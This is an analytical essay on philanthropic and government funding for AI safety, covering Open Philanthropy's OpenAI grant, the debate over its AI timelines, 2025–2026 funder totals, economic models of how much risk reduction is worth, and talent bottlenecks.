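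*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) reports that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. In October 2017, MIRI received an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties made Karnofsky badly placed to judge whether OpenAI would develop powerful AI responsibly, though they aren't evidence that he disbelieved the forecast.

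Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. The board fired Altman in 2023, but he quickly returned, which showed that a board seat gave much less control than it seemed to. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without the grant. The funder was clearly acting on a short timeline, but it is much less clear that the grant paid for safety. Tallinn made a similar choice in 2021, when he led Anthropic's first large funding round.

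### Were its timelines too long?

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy and its allies had "bad AI timelines" and badly underestimated the chance of ruin, and that these beliefs determined where the money went. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which had received relatively little money from Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky offered two reports as examples. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need, and got a median date of about 2050. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith later multiplied the probabilities of several steps and put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky said that staff had told him to expect funding decisions based on roughly these views. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines and greater fears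 had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT.

The charge is weakest against the Oxford researchers he included in it. Toby Ord replied that in 2017 he had collected forecasts from eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute, including himself. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, well within 30 years.

Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra was forecasting a very demanding milestone, AI that could make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. A date of about 2050 for that could still prove right.

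In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter agreed that a median AI timeline of 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin fairly summarized Open Philanthropy's views around 2020. But the commenter thought these views had made little difference to which technical research Open Philanthropy funded. People usually plan for AI coming soon, because that is the case they can most easily influence.

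A reply made a similar argument. It is evidently by Karnofsky, since its author oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022. He had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. A 10% to 50% chance of powerful AI by 2036 had seemed to him "plenty to motivate urgent action". In his 2021 piece *Where AI forecasting stands today*, he gave more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031.

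These replies explain the choice of projects better than the size of the budget. Consider a funder who spends on AI safety until the last dollar does only as much good as a dollar spent on malaria nets. Raising the chance that AI arrives in time to matter from 10% to 50% makes safety work five times as valuable, so the funder keeps spending until the returns have fallen fivefold. If removing twice as much risk takes four times as much work, as in the earlier calculation about waiting, the best budget grows by a factor of 25. If returns fall faster, so that each doubling of the budget removes only the same additional amount of risk, the best budget grows by a factor of five. In either case, two funders could choose the same first project and still disagree widely about how many to fund.

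Yudkowsky complained that a mild warning can do harm. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who tells everyone there is a 10% chance of trouble by next week, just as they are starting to look for the lifeboats. Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but wouldn't say so openly, because they feared that others would conclude AI was important to build and would ignore the danger. If this recollection is accurate, the published forecasts were milder than some of the private ones.

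Karnofsky gave the chance of AI within 20 years as a reason for making AI a priority and for the OpenAI grant. Yudkowsky is probably right that a 30-year median for human-level AI was too long, but he is wrong if he thinks shorter timelines didn't affect funding.

### How much money there is now

Open Philanthropy gave away $2.8 billion from 2017 to 2024, and about $336 million of it (12%) went to AI safety, according to a funding overview quoted by Longterm Wiki. That averages $42 million a year. In 2025, by its own count, it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It gave over $1 billion across all causes that year, so AI's share had risen to as much as a third.

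In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote that transformative AI may arrive soon. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the organization's response, which includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. That is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Its grantmaking in other causes may not have changed. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* argues that grantmakers outside catastrophic risk still mostly plan as if AI won't transform their fields.

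Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these figures, many of them rough estimates:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
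| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice, because some of these funders give to each other. The 2026 column also includes money that funders planned to give but may not have given. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it hadn't published a list. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. The grants on its published lists for 2026, plus three large ones missing from them, came to about $527 million by November.

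The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Tallinn's money. Its main round almost doubled in 2026, but only because Moskovitz contributed $29 million. Tallinn's share stayed at about $34 million, although he also promised money to newer funds.

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses a far lower figure for 2025, $220 million for "strict" AI safety from all donors together. The post doesn't list what this includes, so nobody can fully reconcile it with Manifund's numbers, but several choices pull them apart:

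- Manifund's $409 million adds up everything in two of Coefficient's funds. One is for advanced AI ($324 million) and the other is for catastrophic risks more broadly ($85 million).
- A strict definition might leave out policy, computer security, and training for people new to the field.
- Coefficient awarded the training organization BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years in 2025. This adds $25.6 million to the 2025 total if it counts when the funder awards it, but only about $8.5 million if it counts when BlueDot can spend it.

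Coefficient's published 2025 total for its broader fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

### Governments

The British government put an initial £100 million into an AI taskforce in 2023, about three times what Open Philanthropy was giving to AI safety in an average year. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. That October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely. Since he called this unlikely, gave no date, and said people needn't lose sleep over it yet, £100 million was a serious response to the risk as the government saw it.

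The United States gave its own AI safety institute about $10 million in 2024, or three cents per American. In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's AI adviser, said he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years, probably during Donald Trump's presidency. If he already believed that in office, the budget looks tiny. But Biden's administration also restricted chip exports and made companies report their largest training runs, which a safety budget doesn't measure.

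Public research programs are also modest. The British institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, some of it from foundations and from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. AI Forge, a program of two American research agencies, offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year of work on understanding and controlling AI.

Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, gave $700,000 for two projects testing whether models manipulate people. The European Union's AI Office needed such tests before August, when it gained the power to enforce its rules. The charity's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the office and the American and British institutes as small teams that need to grow quickly. Founders Pledge has a reason to stress the gaps it fills. Still, a regulator that oversees some of the world's richest companies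 shouldn't depend on charity for its tests.

### A comparison with Nvidia

Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, it takes in $463 billion a year. Coefficient's $409 million is 0.09% of that.

The comparison understates spending on safety. It sets a 2025 figure from one funder against sales from late 2026, and leaves out governments, other donors and the labs' own safety spending. Using all of Manifund's expected giving for 2026 raises the share to 0.4%. Much of Nvidia's revenue also comes from chips that run existing products, and an alignment researcher may need few chips. The ratio is good evidence that the world spends vastly more on AI than donors spend on its safety, but it doesn't show how much anyone should spend.

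### What reducing the risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts with the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US income per person. He also notes that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

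His model has these baseline assumptions:

- AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, which comes all at once in ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

With these numbers, the best amount to spend in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones later told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, which is over 500 times Manifund's total for 2025.

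However, the baseline numbers in the March 2025 version are inconsistent. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's income. Yet spending 15.8% of income each year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's income and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to include only one year of spending, although people would pay for ten.

Charging for all ten years gives a very different answer. Under Jones's assumptions, the first dollars remove the removable risk at a rate of 69% per year's GDP, and the life that people would have left in ten years is worth about 122 years of income today. The first dollar therefore buys

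0.69 × 0.5% × 122 ≈ $0.42

worth of safety. Later dollars buy even less, so the best amount at a 1% risk is zero. Spending starts to pay once the risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year.

So someone who accepts the researchers' median risk estimate can agree with Jones that the world spends far too little, but someone who thinks the risk is 1% would need another reason to agree, such as concern for future generations. In either case, the answer also depends on a guess about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

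*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to make AI certainly safe, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. No real program can offer that certainty, so the figure is better read as the value of solving the problem than as a budget for working on it.

### Was money the limit?

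Funders have often said they couldn't find enough good people and projects. In 2016 this was believable, because few researchers worked on AI safety and Karnofsky saw few projects ready for funding. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post remembered the same shortage in 2020.

The complaint in 2026 is more specific. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which advertises jobs on Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but have too few people to find and check projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If employing that person cost $300,000, that would be about 1% of the money. Funders can easily afford more grantmakers, but they may struggle to find people whose judgment they trust with that much money.

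Some of the delay also came from the funder's own rules. In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and changed its approval process so that a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It could have made both changes earlier, even without more researchers in the field.

Money for small projects was scarce. Manifund reports that a new program called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give away in 2026 and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the program funded only 33, at an average of about $30,000 each. Funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, less than half a percent of what Coefficient gave the year before. Some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere, and a reviewer's endorsement doesn't prove that a project was good.

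Organizers of larger rounds also found more to fund than they had planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main round and recommended $63 million. There may have been plenty of good projects, or evaluators may have lowered their standards when more money became available. Nobody will know which until the projects have had time to produce results.

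The shortage of useful projects may worsen before it eases. In Chuzeville's scenario, donations for strict AI safety jump from $410 million in 2027 to $6.8 billion in 2028, as the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders become able to give away much more of their wealth. The field could put only about $920 million of that to good use in the first year, and would not catch up until 2033. The scenario rests on guesses about share prices and donors' plans, and the money would make the field dependent on the success of the companies it is supposed to keep safe.

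A shortage of talent did limit donors, but they could have done more to ease it. Training people was one of the plans Karnofsky listed in 2016. A student who entered the field through a fellowship that year could have ten years' experience by now, and might be one of the grantmakers or research leaders that funders can't find.
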